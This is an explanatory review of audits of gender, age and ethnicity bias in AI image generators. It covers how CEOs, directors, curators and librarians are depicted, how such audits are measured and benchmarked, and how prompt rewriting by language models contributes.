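# How AI image generators depict executives, directors and experts

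## How generators fill in unspecified people, and how audits measure the result

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Widely used examples include the image models in OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Imagen, and Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download. People often ask for someone in a role, such as "a CEO" or "a museum curator", without mentioning gender, age or ethnicity. Such a prompt is under-specified. The picture still has to show a particular person, so the generator fills in the missing attributes. When someone runs the same prompt many times, the resulting mix of people is the generator's default depiction of the role.

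Researchers have audited how image generators depict people by default since photorealistic generators became widely available in 2022. In a typical audit, they count how many of the pictured chief executives look like men and compare the count with a standard. How they count and which standard they choose can both change the result.

### From words to a picture

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, April 2026), a survey, describes three components that most generators share. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A generative backbone then produces a compressed version of the image, which saves computing, and a decoder expands it to full size. In a diffusion model, the backbone starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of a few dozen steps, using the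 embedding to guide every step. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a single picture reveals little about a generator's default depiction.

During training, the backbone learns from captioned web pictures which visual features tend to accompany which words, and no component looks up who actually holds a job. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model's output follows such data. They used software to label about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women. For more than 2,000 social categories, they then compared the share of women in the matching training pictures with the share in pictures generated by two early versions of Stable Diffusion. In a straight-line fit, the training share accounted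 for about 64% of the variation between categories in the generated share. The rest may come from subtler patterns in the data or from the models themselves. Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who did not look white.

Captions add a further skew because people mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that captions mentioned gender for 68% of training pictures of female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. Pictures whose captions say "mechanic" without giving a gender therefore show men more often than pictures of mechanics do overall, and a prompt that leaves out gender resembles those captions. In the same study, women made up 25% of all training pictures of engineers, but only 10% of those whose captions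 gave no gender, the same share that Stable Diffusion produced.

Generators are commonly said to exaggerate what they learned. Smith and colleagues hold that the backbone often does so, citing the fall from 25% to 10% for engineers. The original analysis, by Seshadri and colleagues, supports a weaker conclusion. It first measured an average amplification of 12.57 percentage points across 62 occupations. The figure fell to 4.35 when they compared the output only with training captions that resembled the prompts and had no gender words. Most of the apparent exaggeration therefore came from differences between the prompts and the captions.

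### Where a language model comes in

In the simplest arrangement, the user's own words go to the text encoder. A two-stage system adds prompt rewriting, in which a language model changes or expands the text before the image model receives it. OpenAI adopted prompt rewriting for ChatGPT in October 2023, when, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it added DALL·E 3 to the chatbot. If the language model expands "a CEO" into a paragraph about a silver-haired man in a navy suit, it has specified his gender and age before the image model starts. Rewriting also lets a company add its own wording about gender or ethnicity, as OpenAI has done.

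In March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into its chat model, so one model could now interpret the request and produce the picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new system as autoregressive, meaning it builds its output piece by piece and predicts each piece from the request and the pieces before it.

OpenAI's system still rewrites prompts after this change. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a page of documentation for developers, the chat model revises the prompt before a GPT Image model runs, and developers can read the new text in a field named "revised_prompt". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a new thinking mode, in which the system reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before it produces the image. According to *Image generation*, developers can call the GPT-Image-2.5 models of September 2026 directly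 or through a chat model. An auditor who sends "a CEO" directly to the image model may therefore be testing something different from what a ChatGPT user gets. OpenAI published demographic measurements for the 2025 system, but neither the card for Images 2.0 nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) contains any.

Some downloadable generators use a language model as the text encoder, guided by a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not write. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such generators with four that have older encoders, using 1,024 prompts and ten images per prompt. The generators with a language model followed prompts more closely and showed more demographic skew. The two groups also differ in their developers and training, so this comparison cannot isolate the language model's effect.

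In a second, more direct test, Park and colleagues removed the system prompt and left the rest of the generator unchanged. Gender associations in the embeddings weakened, and fewer gendered words appeared when they decoded the embeddings back into text. With the system prompt in place, the decoded text and the finished images agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. Some of that agreement would arise by chance wherever both text and images lean heavily towards men.

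### Building an audit

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, divide the usual audit into three steps: the auditor writes neutral prompts, generates several images from each, and determines the gender of the people shown. The auditor then compares the result with a benchmark, usually labour statistics or equal shares of each gender.

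Audits differ most in how they distribute their images. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) concentrated on producing many images per occupation. They generated 100 images for each of 20 occupations with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. Because wording can shift the outcome, they divided each set of 100 equally among five phrasings ("a photo of a…", "a headshot of a…" and so on). They measured the shift as the standard deviation of the male share across phrasings, which averaged between 9.6 and 13.3 points, depending on the model. Part of this variation is noise. With 20 images per phrasing, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 9 points for a role that a model shows as male 77% of the time.

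*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial models on 75 prompts for people at work, with one image per prompt from each model. This design can rank models, but it cannot establish how any one of them depicts a particular role by default, because a single image cannot show the mix of people a model would generate for that role. Amazon's Titan Image Generator declined nine prompts, mostly for authority figures, and Amazon's Nova Canvas declined one, for a school principal. An audit of how models depict executives and directors should report such refusals, since they remove images of the people it is studying.

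### What a label records

The people in generated images are synthetic, so auditors have no real identity to check. As Contreras points out about gender, they can record only the visual cues that viewers read as male or female. Every label is therefore a perceived attribute, assigned by a human viewer or by software.

Human viewers mostly agree on gender when the picture is clear. Two annotators who labelled 6,000 images for Lyu and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They could not assign a gender to 12.48% of the images, because the picture showed several people, nobody, or someone without a visible face.

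Software may label such images anyway. When Lyu and colleagues compared seven automated classifiers with the human labels, the worst one overstated one model's bias score by 26.95%, largely because its filter discarded about 81% of the usable pictures. All seven mislabelled women more often than men. The commercial service Face++, for example, labelled 98% of men correctly but only 77% of women.

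The effect of such errors depends on the true mix of men and women. At Face++'s error rates, the software would classify a set of 50 men and 50 women as roughly 60 men and 40 women, so a balanced system would look biased. In a set of 90 men and 10 women, the errors nearly cancel, and the software would count about nine women. Classifier error therefore matters more for roles near an even split than for those that a system shows almost entirely as men.

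Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program developed mainly on photographs of real people. One of them checked 50 images and agreed with the software on 48. DeepFace assigned a gender to every image, including those from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Human annotators had been unable to label some images from both models. Those images came from different prompts, but some of DeepFace's labels may well be guesses, though these are unlikely to reverse the largest skews.

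Binary categories also leave out people who look androgynous or non-binary. DeepFace offers only "Man" and "Woman". The automated judge that Contreras used checked only whether the person was a man, so an ambiguous figure could be grouped with women. Subtracting the share of men from 100% may then overstate the share of women.

Ethnicity is even harder to label. In the validation study by Girrbach and colleagues, two people labelled the same 648 pictures, and their agreement was only 0.654. They often disagreed over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The researchers' software agreed with the human labels about as well as the two people agreed with each other, which suggests that a better classifier would not remove the problem. Across the whole collection, the software marked more than half of the detected people as "unclear".

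### The measures

**Example (invented) – 100 pictures of a chief executive**

An auditor runs the prompt "a CEO" 100 times. Viewers label 90 of the pictured people as men and 10 as women. The auditor compares this split with the United States workforce, where women held 31% of chief executive posts in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure that Gupta and Brown use.

| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
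|---|---|---|
| Group share | images labelled as the group ÷ all labelled images × 100 | men 90%, women 10% |
| Distance from parity | absolute value of (share of men − 50) | 40 points |
| Amplification gap | women's share in the images − women's share in the occupation | 10 − 31 = −21 points |
| Shannon entropy, scaled from 0 to 1 | −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) ÷ log K, where p₁ to p_K are the shares of the K groups | 0.47 |
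| Heterogeneous output frequency | prompts that yield more than one value of the attribute ÷ all prompts × 100 | 100% (one prompt out of one) |
| 95% confidence interval for a share p | p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the number of images | 90% ± 5.9 points |

Distance from parity ignores direction, so 90 women and 10 men would also score 40. The amplification gap keeps the direction, so a negative value means the images show a smaller share of women than the occupation has. This gap compares the images with the workforce, whereas Seshadri and colleagues measure amplification against the training data, by subtracting the training pictures' distance from parity from that of the generated ones. A system could reproduce its training data exactly and still have a large gap from the workforce.

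Auditors need to calculate these figures for each role before averaging them. If a system showed every chief executive as a man and every nurse as a woman, an audit with equal numbers of images for the two roles would find an overall share of 50% for each gender. Contreras found a milder version of this pattern. Men appeared in 61.0% of all the images, but in 93.0% of those for stereotypically male professions and 22.5% of those for stereotypically female ones.

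Shannon entropy is 0 when every picture shows the same group and 1 when all groups have equal shares. It can handle more than two groups, so it is useful for ethnicity. OpenAI reported an entropy of 0.17 for gender in DALL·E 3's pictures of individuals, 86% of whom looked male. Treating all those pictures as one pool would give about 0.58. OpenAI may have calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged, which would explain the lower figure because many prompts produced only one gender. The heterogeneous output frequency, the share of prompts that yielded both men and women across 20 runs, was only 35%.

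That last measure is easy to satisfy, since one exception is enough, and it depends on the number of runs. If a system shows women 10% of the time, 20 pictures have an 88% chance of including at least one woman, while five pictures have a 41% chance. Results on this measure are therefore not comparable between audits with different numbers of runs.

The confidence interval accounts for random variation in the images generated. In the example, it runs from about 84% to 96% for the share of men, and from −27 to −15 points for the amplification gap if the workforce figure is exact. For 100 images, the margin is widest, at 9.8 points, when the split is even. With 20 images, the margin around a 90% share would be 13 points. The simple formula fails at the extremes. If all 100 images showed men, it would give a margin of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, would put the lower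 limit at about 96%. Neither method accounts for misread faces or for phrasings the auditor did not try.

### Choosing a benchmark

Even labour statistics depend on judgment as a benchmark, because someone has to match each prompt to an official category. Gupta and Brown matched "scientist" to a group that is 48% female. That group covers fields from physics, which is about 20% female, to psychology, at about 75%, and a picture of a scientist in a laboratory fits some of these fields better than others. Their figures also describe only one country in one year.

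Parity, meaning equal shares regardless of the occupation's actual makeup, avoids the matching problem. If 31% of the chief executives a system generated were women, it would have no amplification gap but would be 19 points short of parity. If half were women, it would reach parity but have a gap of +19 points. No system can meet both benchmarks for this role, so an audit's verdict depends partly on which one its authors prefer. Which benchmark users would choose is a separate empirical question.

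Many researchers make this choice without arguing for it. Smith and colleagues, who reviewed work from 2022 to 2025, describe precise ideals such as a uniform gender distribution as "largely undefended". Among the audits above, Lyu and colleagues treat equal numbers of men and women as fair because earlier studies did, and Park and colleagues score their models by distance from a uniform distribution, for ethnicity as well as gender. Without rejecting parity itself, Smith and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they chose a target and what they give up by choosing it. They also warn that a system can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly.

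The survey also separates target fairness from threshold fairness. In target fairness, a study names an ideal and measures the distance to it. In threshold fairness, it also states how large a deviation is acceptable. Without a threshold, any reduction in skew can be presented as success. The survey doesn't count the studies in each group, and it lists a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi under target fairness in one passage and among examples of threshold fairness in another. It therefore supports the claim that undefended targets are common, but not a specific percentage.

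A company can adopt parity as a standard without saying so. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its data did not imply a single correct balance of gender or race, and that it did not expect entropy, which is highest when groups have equal shares, to be at either extreme. In the same document, however, it counted higher entropy as progress on gender.

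## Chief executives and directors across models

Image generators showed almost all chief executives as men in every audit that gives a figure for the role. Across the six systems with published counts, released between 2022 and 2025, women made up between none and about a tenth of the executives. The gender split for directors varies much more between models. One model showed a man every time it was asked for a hospital director, while another did so in only a fifth of its pictures. There is little evidence on either role for the systems current in late 2026.

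### The audits of 2023

Much of the early evidence comes from *Stable Bias*, a 2023 study by Luccioni and colleagues that Gupta and Brown later set out to extend. It examined how OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and versions 1.4 and 2 of Stable Diffusion depicted about 150 occupations, including "CEO" and "director". Newer systems have since replaced all three.

Luccioni and colleagues generated pictures from prompts that varied gender and ethnicity, then used software to sort them into 12 groups by visual similarity. They assigned each occupational picture to the group it most resembled, rather than labelling the person in it directly. One group came mainly from prompts that specified a man or no gender, and "White", "Caucasian" or no ethnicity. This group took in 98.1% of DALL·E 2's pictures of chief executives and 97.6% of its pictures of directors.

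Resemblance to a group is an indirect measure of gender. The researchers also ran two programs on the pictures, one that wrote captions and one that answered a question about the person's gender. The table gives the share of women among the pictures for which a program named a gender. Where the two programs' results differed, it gives a range.

| System | CEO | Director | Executive assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
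| DALL·E 2 | 0% | under 1% | 76–80% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8–10% | 12–14% | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 3–4% | 5–6% | 99% |

All three systems therefore associated men with leading a business and women with assisting a business leader. The newer version of Stable Diffusion showed fewer women in charge than the older one.

The audit compared these pictures with United States labour statistics, in which women held 29.1% of chief executive posts and 39.6% of director posts. The audit also gives 39.6% for producers, which suggests that the director figure comes from a category for people who produce and direct films, plays and broadcasts. It therefore provides little information about company directors, and "director" on its own could mean either a company director or someone who directs films, plays or broadcasts.

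A second study from 2023, by Bianchi and colleagues, helped establish the claim that generators exaggerate real inequalities. According to Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) in *GLEaN*, it compared the gender and ethnicity of generated workers with United States labour statistics and concluded that models such as Stable Diffusion amplify occupational stereotypes. Explicit requests for counter-stereotypic images had only a limited effect in that study, according to Balestri (2026) in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*.

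### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested whether successive versions of Stable Diffusion had improved. Across their 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations, DeepFace classified 76.4% of the people as men. The male share rose from 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 81.0% in Stable Diffusion XL, then fell to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown call this a deployment gap because XL, one of the most widely used versions, was more skewed toward men than its predecessors and its successor.

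The fall in the newest version barely affected positions of authority. Men have historically dominated half of the 20 occupations, including chief executive and judge, and women have dominated the other half, including nurse and teacher. Gupta and Brown report averages from which the male share for each half can be calculated.

| Version | Men, all 20 roles | Men, ten female-dominated roles | Men, ten male-dominated roles | Average distance from parity |
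|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | about 60% | 93–94% | 28.9 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | about 59% | about 96% | 31.5 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 65.5% | about 97% | 32.5 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 45.2% | about 95% | 29.1 points |

Between XL and 3 Medium, the male share fell by 20 points in the female-dominated roles but by only about 2 points in the male-dominated ones. The average distance from parity ended almost at its version 1.5 level. More women appeared overall, but the increase was mostly in jobs people already associate with women.

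The text of the study gives no separate percentages for chief executives or judges, but it reports that women fell short of their share of the workforce in every role, except mechanic and pilot in some versions. All four versions must therefore have shown women as less than 31% of chief executives and less than 34% of judges.

Stable Diffusion XL's 1,000 pictures of male-dominated roles contained about 35 women. At least 24 of them were pilots, engineers, scientists, programmers, firefighters or construction workers, which leaves about a dozen women at most in the 400 pictures of chief executives, judges, surgeons and mechanics. Judges were the least ethnically varied of the 20 roles, with DeepFace labelling 68.8% of them white across the four versions. That figure is only a rough guide because people and software agree poorly on ethnicity.

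Ding and colleagues tested the same XL model with 40 prompts, including "a business executive" and "a leader". For each prompt, they aligned many pictures and took the median value of each pixel to make one composite face. Software classified only six of the 40 composites as women. A composite shows what is typical but not how large the majority is, so a model that showed men 60% of the time could produce much the same face as one that showed them 99% of the time.

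Gupta and Brown also report that the results became more sensitive to phrasing. The standard deviation across phrasings rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 12.0 in versions 2.1 and XL, and 13.3 in 3 Medium. Chance may explain some of this increase. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points when a role is 95% male, but about 11 points when it is 45% male, and version 3 Medium moved many female-dominated roles towards an even split, where chance produces more variation. The same effect would help to explain why female-dominated roles were more sensitive to phrasing in all four versions.

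The study is also limited to models from 2024 or earlier, because the researchers' hardware could not run Stable Diffusion 3.5. One author checked DeepFace's labels on 50 pictures, but the study has 80 combinations of role and model, so the check is too small to show whether the labels are reliable for any single role.

The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 is weaker still, because it used one phrasing and 20 pictures for each of five occupations, none of them a leadership role. Gupta and Brown report that 68.5% of those pictures showed men, although their figures for the five occupations average 70%. They describe this part of the study as exploratory.

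### Newer open models and the effect of the job title

*T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct figures for chief executives. The researchers ran the prompt "a photo of a corporate CEO" 100 times on each of five downloadable models. Nine people of different ethnic backgrounds independently labelled every picture, and the researchers discarded any picture without a majority label. Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Kandinsky 3.0 produced no women, while 3% of the pictures from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev showed women.

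These models depicted executives as men by default, but only some defaulted to white men. Every chief executive from FLUX.1-dev looked white, whereas Qwen-Image showed East Asian people in 95–99% of its pictures for almost every profession. The exception was politicians, 98% of whom looked white.

Results for hospital directors are less uniform. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, asked six downloadable models for portraits of people in five hospital professions. They made each request without an adjective and then with each of four adjectives before the word "portrait". They generated 100 pictures for each combination and labelled them themselves. The table shows the percentage of hospital directors who looked like men.

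| Model | No adjective | Neutral | Aesthetic | Corporate | Beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 99 | 95 | 90 | 93 | 50 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 97 | 94 | 75 | 89 | 72 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 84 | 77 | 97 | 76 | 74 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 72 | 46 | 57 | 25 | 15 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 20 | 11 | 9 | 41 | 2 |

The word "beautiful" reduced the male share in every model except Qwen-Image, which showed only men whatever the wording. Compared with the plain request, "corporate" raised the male share of directors only in FLUX.1-dev. It lowered the share in four models, including HiDream-I1-dev, where it fell from 72% to 25%. Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" strengthens the association with men, but their figures for directors do not support that as a general rule.

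Adjectives also affected the results in the 2023 audit by Luccioni and colleagues, who combined them with every occupation on their list. Across the three systems, 54% of the pictures for "compassionate" workers fell into groups in which "man" was the most common gender word in the prompts, compared with 74% for "decisive" workers. A user who asks for a decisive leader may make a man more likely without mentioning gender.

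The share of women in FLUX.1-dev's images of leaders can depend heavily on the job title. In the hospital study, 80% of its directors were women, and 59% were when the prompt said "corporate". In the test by Sufian and colleagues, only 3% of its corporate chief executives were women. The two studies used different wording and settings, so the title may not explain the whole difference, but results for one kind of leader are still a poor guide to results for another.

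### Commercial systems

Companies do not release the weights of most commercial generators, and they can change hidden instructions without notice. The widest test of such systems in 2025 was the Aymara Image Fairness Evaluation, a 13-model audit by Contreras, who works for Aymara, the company that makes the testing tool. Its prompts were meant to range from entry-level jobs to leadership roles, but the published figures combine them, so there is no separate result for leadership.

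The models differ widely even when results for the 25 stereotypically male professions are combined. Nine of the 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4, showed men in at least 96% of pictures. Amazon's Nova Canvas had the lowest share, at 64%. Contreras takes this as evidence that developers can reduce the skew, and the gap between Nova Canvas and most of the other models is large enough to support this. The claim that Nova Canvas approached parity is less certain, because 25 pictures leave a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

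Amazon's Titan Image Generator came next, at 75%, but that figure covers only 16 pictures because the model refused nine prompts, all from the stereotypically male set.

Runway's Gen-4 exaggerated gender differences more than any other model in the test, by the measure Contreras used to compare the models with labour statistics. Men made up 96% of the people it depicted in stereotypically male jobs and 4% in stereotypically female ones. Because these extremes offset each other, men appeared in 46.7% of its pictures overall, which looks close to parity and was the lowest share of any model.

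Broad job categories can also obscure results for executives. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) tested five models, including the commercial systems Midjourney v6.1 and DALL·E 3, on 151 occupations in English and German. With English prompts, men made up 63% of the people shown in business and management jobs. Other audits found far higher shares for chief executives, but this category includes many other jobs. With German prompts, the share was 60%, possibly because some of them used explicitly feminine job titles.

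Audits of DALL·E 3, a system that OpenAI has since replaced, also contradict one another:

- Klassert and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of men and women across their occupations.
- *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations by the share of women who hold them in Finland. Women made up only 3.2% of DALL·E 3's people in gender-balanced occupations, and none of those in occupations where 60–90% of workers are men. A rival generator, Ideogram, showed 48.4% and 34.8% women in the same two groups.
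- Cordero, Zhao and colleagues, in *Unveiling Bias*, requested 100 pictures of "a person in a corporate meeting" and found that 75.8% of them showed women.

The last result is the clearest counterexample to the male default in business settings. However, a person shown in a meeting is not necessarily in charge of it, and a single researcher labelled all the pictures. The published tables also give identical gender and ethnicity percentages for maids and mechanics, which suggests a copying error in at least one of those rows.

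Different occupations and wording probably explain part of the disagreement, and prompt rewriting may explain more. In OpenAI's own test, 86% of the individuals looked male, which is closer to the Finnish comparison than to the other two. None of these studies gives a figure for chief executives in DALL·E 3.

There is even less evidence on later systems. A limited search of preprints found no audit of how GPT Image 2 or 2.5, Google's Nano Banana models, Midjourney v8 or FLUX.2 depict executives, though one may exist elsewhere. Two studies from 2026 come close. One of them, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), tested 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro, Midjourney v8 and FLUX.2. It studied attractiveness, and most of its prompts specified the person's sex and ethnicity. Its eight occupations included doctor, lawyer and retail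 worker, but no executive.

Balestri left gender and ethnicity open but did not specify a job either. The study collected 3,200 pictures from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic", using GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana model. More than 96% of the people looked white in both systems, but Google's model skewed towards women and OpenAI's towards men. These results cannot show how either system depicts "a CEO", but the gender difference is a reason not to assume that findings about one company's generator apply to another's.

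### Whether the pictures exaggerate reality

Whether generators exaggerate male dominance among chief executives depends on which executives are included. Women make up 31% of chief executives in the official United States figure, which covers organisations of every size. Their share was about 10% in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The table compares both figures with the six published counts. A negative gap means the pictures showed a smaller share of women than the comparison figure.

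| System | Women among pictured CEOs | Gap from all US chief executives | Gap from Fortune 500 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 0% | −31 points | −10 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8–10% | −21 to −23 points | 0 to −2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 3–4% | −27 to −28 points | −6 to −7 points |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3% | −28 points | −7 points |
| Kandinsky 3.0 | 0% | −31 points | −10 points |
| Qwen-Image | 0% | −31 points | −10 points |

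Every system greatly under-represented women relative to all chief executives. Compared with the Fortune 500, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was roughly accurate, and the gaps for the others shrank by about two-thirds or more but did not disappear. FLUX.1-dev showed 3 women in 100 pictures, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 8.5%. For a model that showed no women in 100 pictures, the upper limit is about 4%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the shortfall in the three newer models, even against the Fortune 500.

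Neither benchmark is clearly right. "A corporate CEO", the wording that Sufian and colleagues used, suggests a large company and so fits the Fortune 500 better. "A CEO" could just as well run a firm of 20 people. The models learn from web photographs, which probably show the heads of famous companies far more often than those of small ones. That could help explain why the generated images are closer to the Fortune 500 figure, but it would not make them representative of all CEOs.

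Both benchmarks are also American, which makes them an odd standard for Qwen-Image's mostly East Asian executives. The choice of country can change the result for other jobs too. Contreras found that men's share of pictures of stereotypically male professions exceeded their share of the workforce by 11.9 percentage points using United States data, but by 8.5 using global data. Klassert and colleagues used German employment statistics and found no general exaggeration. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five models they tested showed a smaller share of men than in the German workforce.

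## Curators and librarians: which part of the system chooses the person

Counting the people in finished pictures shows a generator's default depiction, but not which part of the system produced it. When ChatGPT used DALL·E 3, the language model, ChatGPT-4o, wrote a prompt and DALL·E made an image from it. A museum curator's gender, age or ethnicity could come from either step.

Dirk Spennemann, a researcher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, separated the two stages by saving the text that passed between them. The studies cover curators and librarians. In the United States, 60.2% of curators and 82.5% of librarians were women in 2017, so a male default for these jobs cannot simply reflect the workforce, as it partly might for the heads of large companies.

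### Comparing the written prompt with the picture

For *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?*, Spennemann (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to think about a type of museum or library and the people who work there, then to show "a typical curator" or "a typical librarian" inside it. ChatGPT wrote the prompt for DALL·E without further guidance. Spennemann saved the image and the prompt displayed beside it, then deleted the chat so that it could not influence the next request.

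Comparing the prompt with the picture shows where an attribute came from. If the prompt specifies a woman, the gender came from the language model. If the prompt leaves gender open, it came from the image model. If the prompt specifies a woman and the picture shows a man, the image model did not follow the prompt. The word "typical" invites a stereotype more directly than "a curator" does, so plainer requests might give different results.

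Some of the study's figures also conflict. The abstract gives a total of 770 images, but the table on gender covers 680. In the text, men make up 84.9% of the images whose prompts gave no indication of gender, but the counts in the table work out to 74.8%. The gender figures below are based on the table.

| Gender cue in ChatGPT's prompt | Prompts | Pictures of women | Pictures of men |
|---|---|---|---|
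| A woman | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| A man | 39 | 2 | 37 |
| Either a woman or a man | 52 | 24 | 28 |
| A tailored suit | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| A blazer | 104 | 5 | 99 |
| Clothing for either gender, such as a cardigan | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| None | 412 | 104 | 308 |
| All prompts | 680 | 187 | 493 |

ChatGPT specified one gender in only 79 prompts, about 12% of the total, and divided them almost evenly between women and men. DALL·E did not follow the stated gender in five of those 79 pictures, or 6.3%. When the prompt contained no gender cue, DALL·E showed a man three times out of four.

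DALL·E produced 493 men among the 680 pictures, 153 more than an even split. Two-thirds of that surplus came from prompts with no gender cue. Almost all the rest came from prompts that mentioned a blazer or a tailored suit.

It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT or DALL·E was responsible for the men in blazers, because ChatGPT chose the garment and DALL·E put it on a man 95% of the time. Spennemann attributes the result to DALL·E, since ChatGPT also wrote "blazer" into 28.5% of the prompts for a separate set of 200 pictures of women. But the profession may have mattered more than the garment. *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (Spennemann, 2025) later examined 230 curator prompts, of which 97 specified a blazer and 123 didn't specify clothing. Only eight of the 230 pictures showed women, so at least 93% of the curators were men even when the prompt didn't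 specify clothing.

Mentioning both genders seems to have had a clearer effect. Women appeared in 46% of pictures when the prompt allowed for either a woman or a man, and in 25% when it gave no cue. The two groups may contain different mixes of curators and librarians, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Offering a choice of clothes had little effect. Spennemann ran a prompt that offered "a tailored suit or a chic dress" ten times and got eight men, one woman and one mixed pair. With the dress first, he got seven men, one woman, one mixed pair and one pair of men.

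Spennemann concludes that DALL·E introduced most of the bias when it filled in details that ChatGPT had left unspecified. The gender counts support this conclusion about where the skew arose, but ChatGPT may still be partly responsible, because it could have specified a gender and usually did not.

### Age and ethnicity

The two models differed on age. ChatGPT specified an age in 22.6% of its prompts, and in 62% of those it described someone middle-aged. When the prompt gave no age, DALL·E made 59% of the people young, 34% middle-aged and 7% old. Spennemann judged these ages from the faces, counting 20 to 34 as young and 35 to 49 as middle-aged, and sought a second opinion on unclear cases. In the United States, people aged 34 or under made up 22% of librarians in 2017 and 33% of curators in 2020.

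The default age was even younger in the set of 200 women, who worked in cultural and creative jobs ranging from librarian to film director. ChatGPT gave no age in 92% of those prompts, and DALL·E made 88% of the women in the resulting pictures look young. The wider range of jobs may explain part of the difference from the first set.

Ethnicity is the trait most clearly attributable to DALL·E, because none of the 680 prompts mentioned it. Of the resulting pictures, 673 showed people who looked white, six showed people with Asian features and one showed a person with Hispanic features. All 200 women in the other set also looked white. White people made up about 86% of American librarians and curators in 2017, so DALL·E reflected the majority but left out almost everyone else.

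Although ChatGPT left ethnicity out of these prompts, other prompts rewritten for DALL·E 3 have included it. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, collected the rewritten prompts that OpenAI's developer interface returned for pictures of people from 206 countries doing everyday activities. Many of them specified gender, race, ethnicity or age, and the most common added word was "diverse". The original requests named a country and often asked for a group, which may explain the difference. The request can therefore affect whether the language model or the image model chooses a person's ethnicity.

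Saved prompts also cannot prove that a word caused a particular feature. Alsudais found "traditional" in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for pictures showing traditional clothing, and in 16.6% of the others. The word may have produced the clothing, or the country and activity may have led to both the word and the clothing.

A stronger test changes the text and keeps the image model the same. The study behind *Replication Data for* (2025), a dataset on generated pictures of livestock, did this by suppressing automatic prompt revision. The pictures then showed cows and pigs in intensive indoor housing, as on most farms in industrialised countries, so in that case the prompt revision had introduced the misleading default. Spennemann's studies do not include an equivalent test for curators.

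### Results by museum and library

The type of museum had little effect on the curators' gender or ethnicity, but a large effect on their age. Spennemann and Robinson (2025), in *When Generative AI Goes to the Museum*, used the same request to produce 50 pictures for each of seven types of museum, and every curator in them looked white.

| Museum | Women | Men who looked young | Men who looked middle-aged |
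|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 2% | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Fashion | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| Natural history | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Social history | 0% | 74% | 26% |
| Science | 0% | 64% | 36% |
| Maritime | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Technology | 0% | 18% | 80% |

Only eight of the 350 curators pictured, or 2.3%, were women. Women made up 58.6% of archivists, curators and museum technicians in the United States in 2022, which gives an amplification gap of about −56 points. The benchmark ranges from 49% in the United Kingdom to 72% in Australia, but the share of women in the images is far below all of these figures. One person scored the images, which matters more for judging whether a curator is young or middle-aged than for a gender result this lopsided.

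ChatGPT described curators more accurately than its pictures depicted them. When the researchers asked it to describe a typical curator, it mentioned growing ethnic diversity and a strong presence of women in social history and fashion museums. Yet its pictures showed no women among the 50 social history curators and only seven among the 50 fashion curators. When the language model writes the prompt for a picture, it does not necessarily include information that it can give in conversation.

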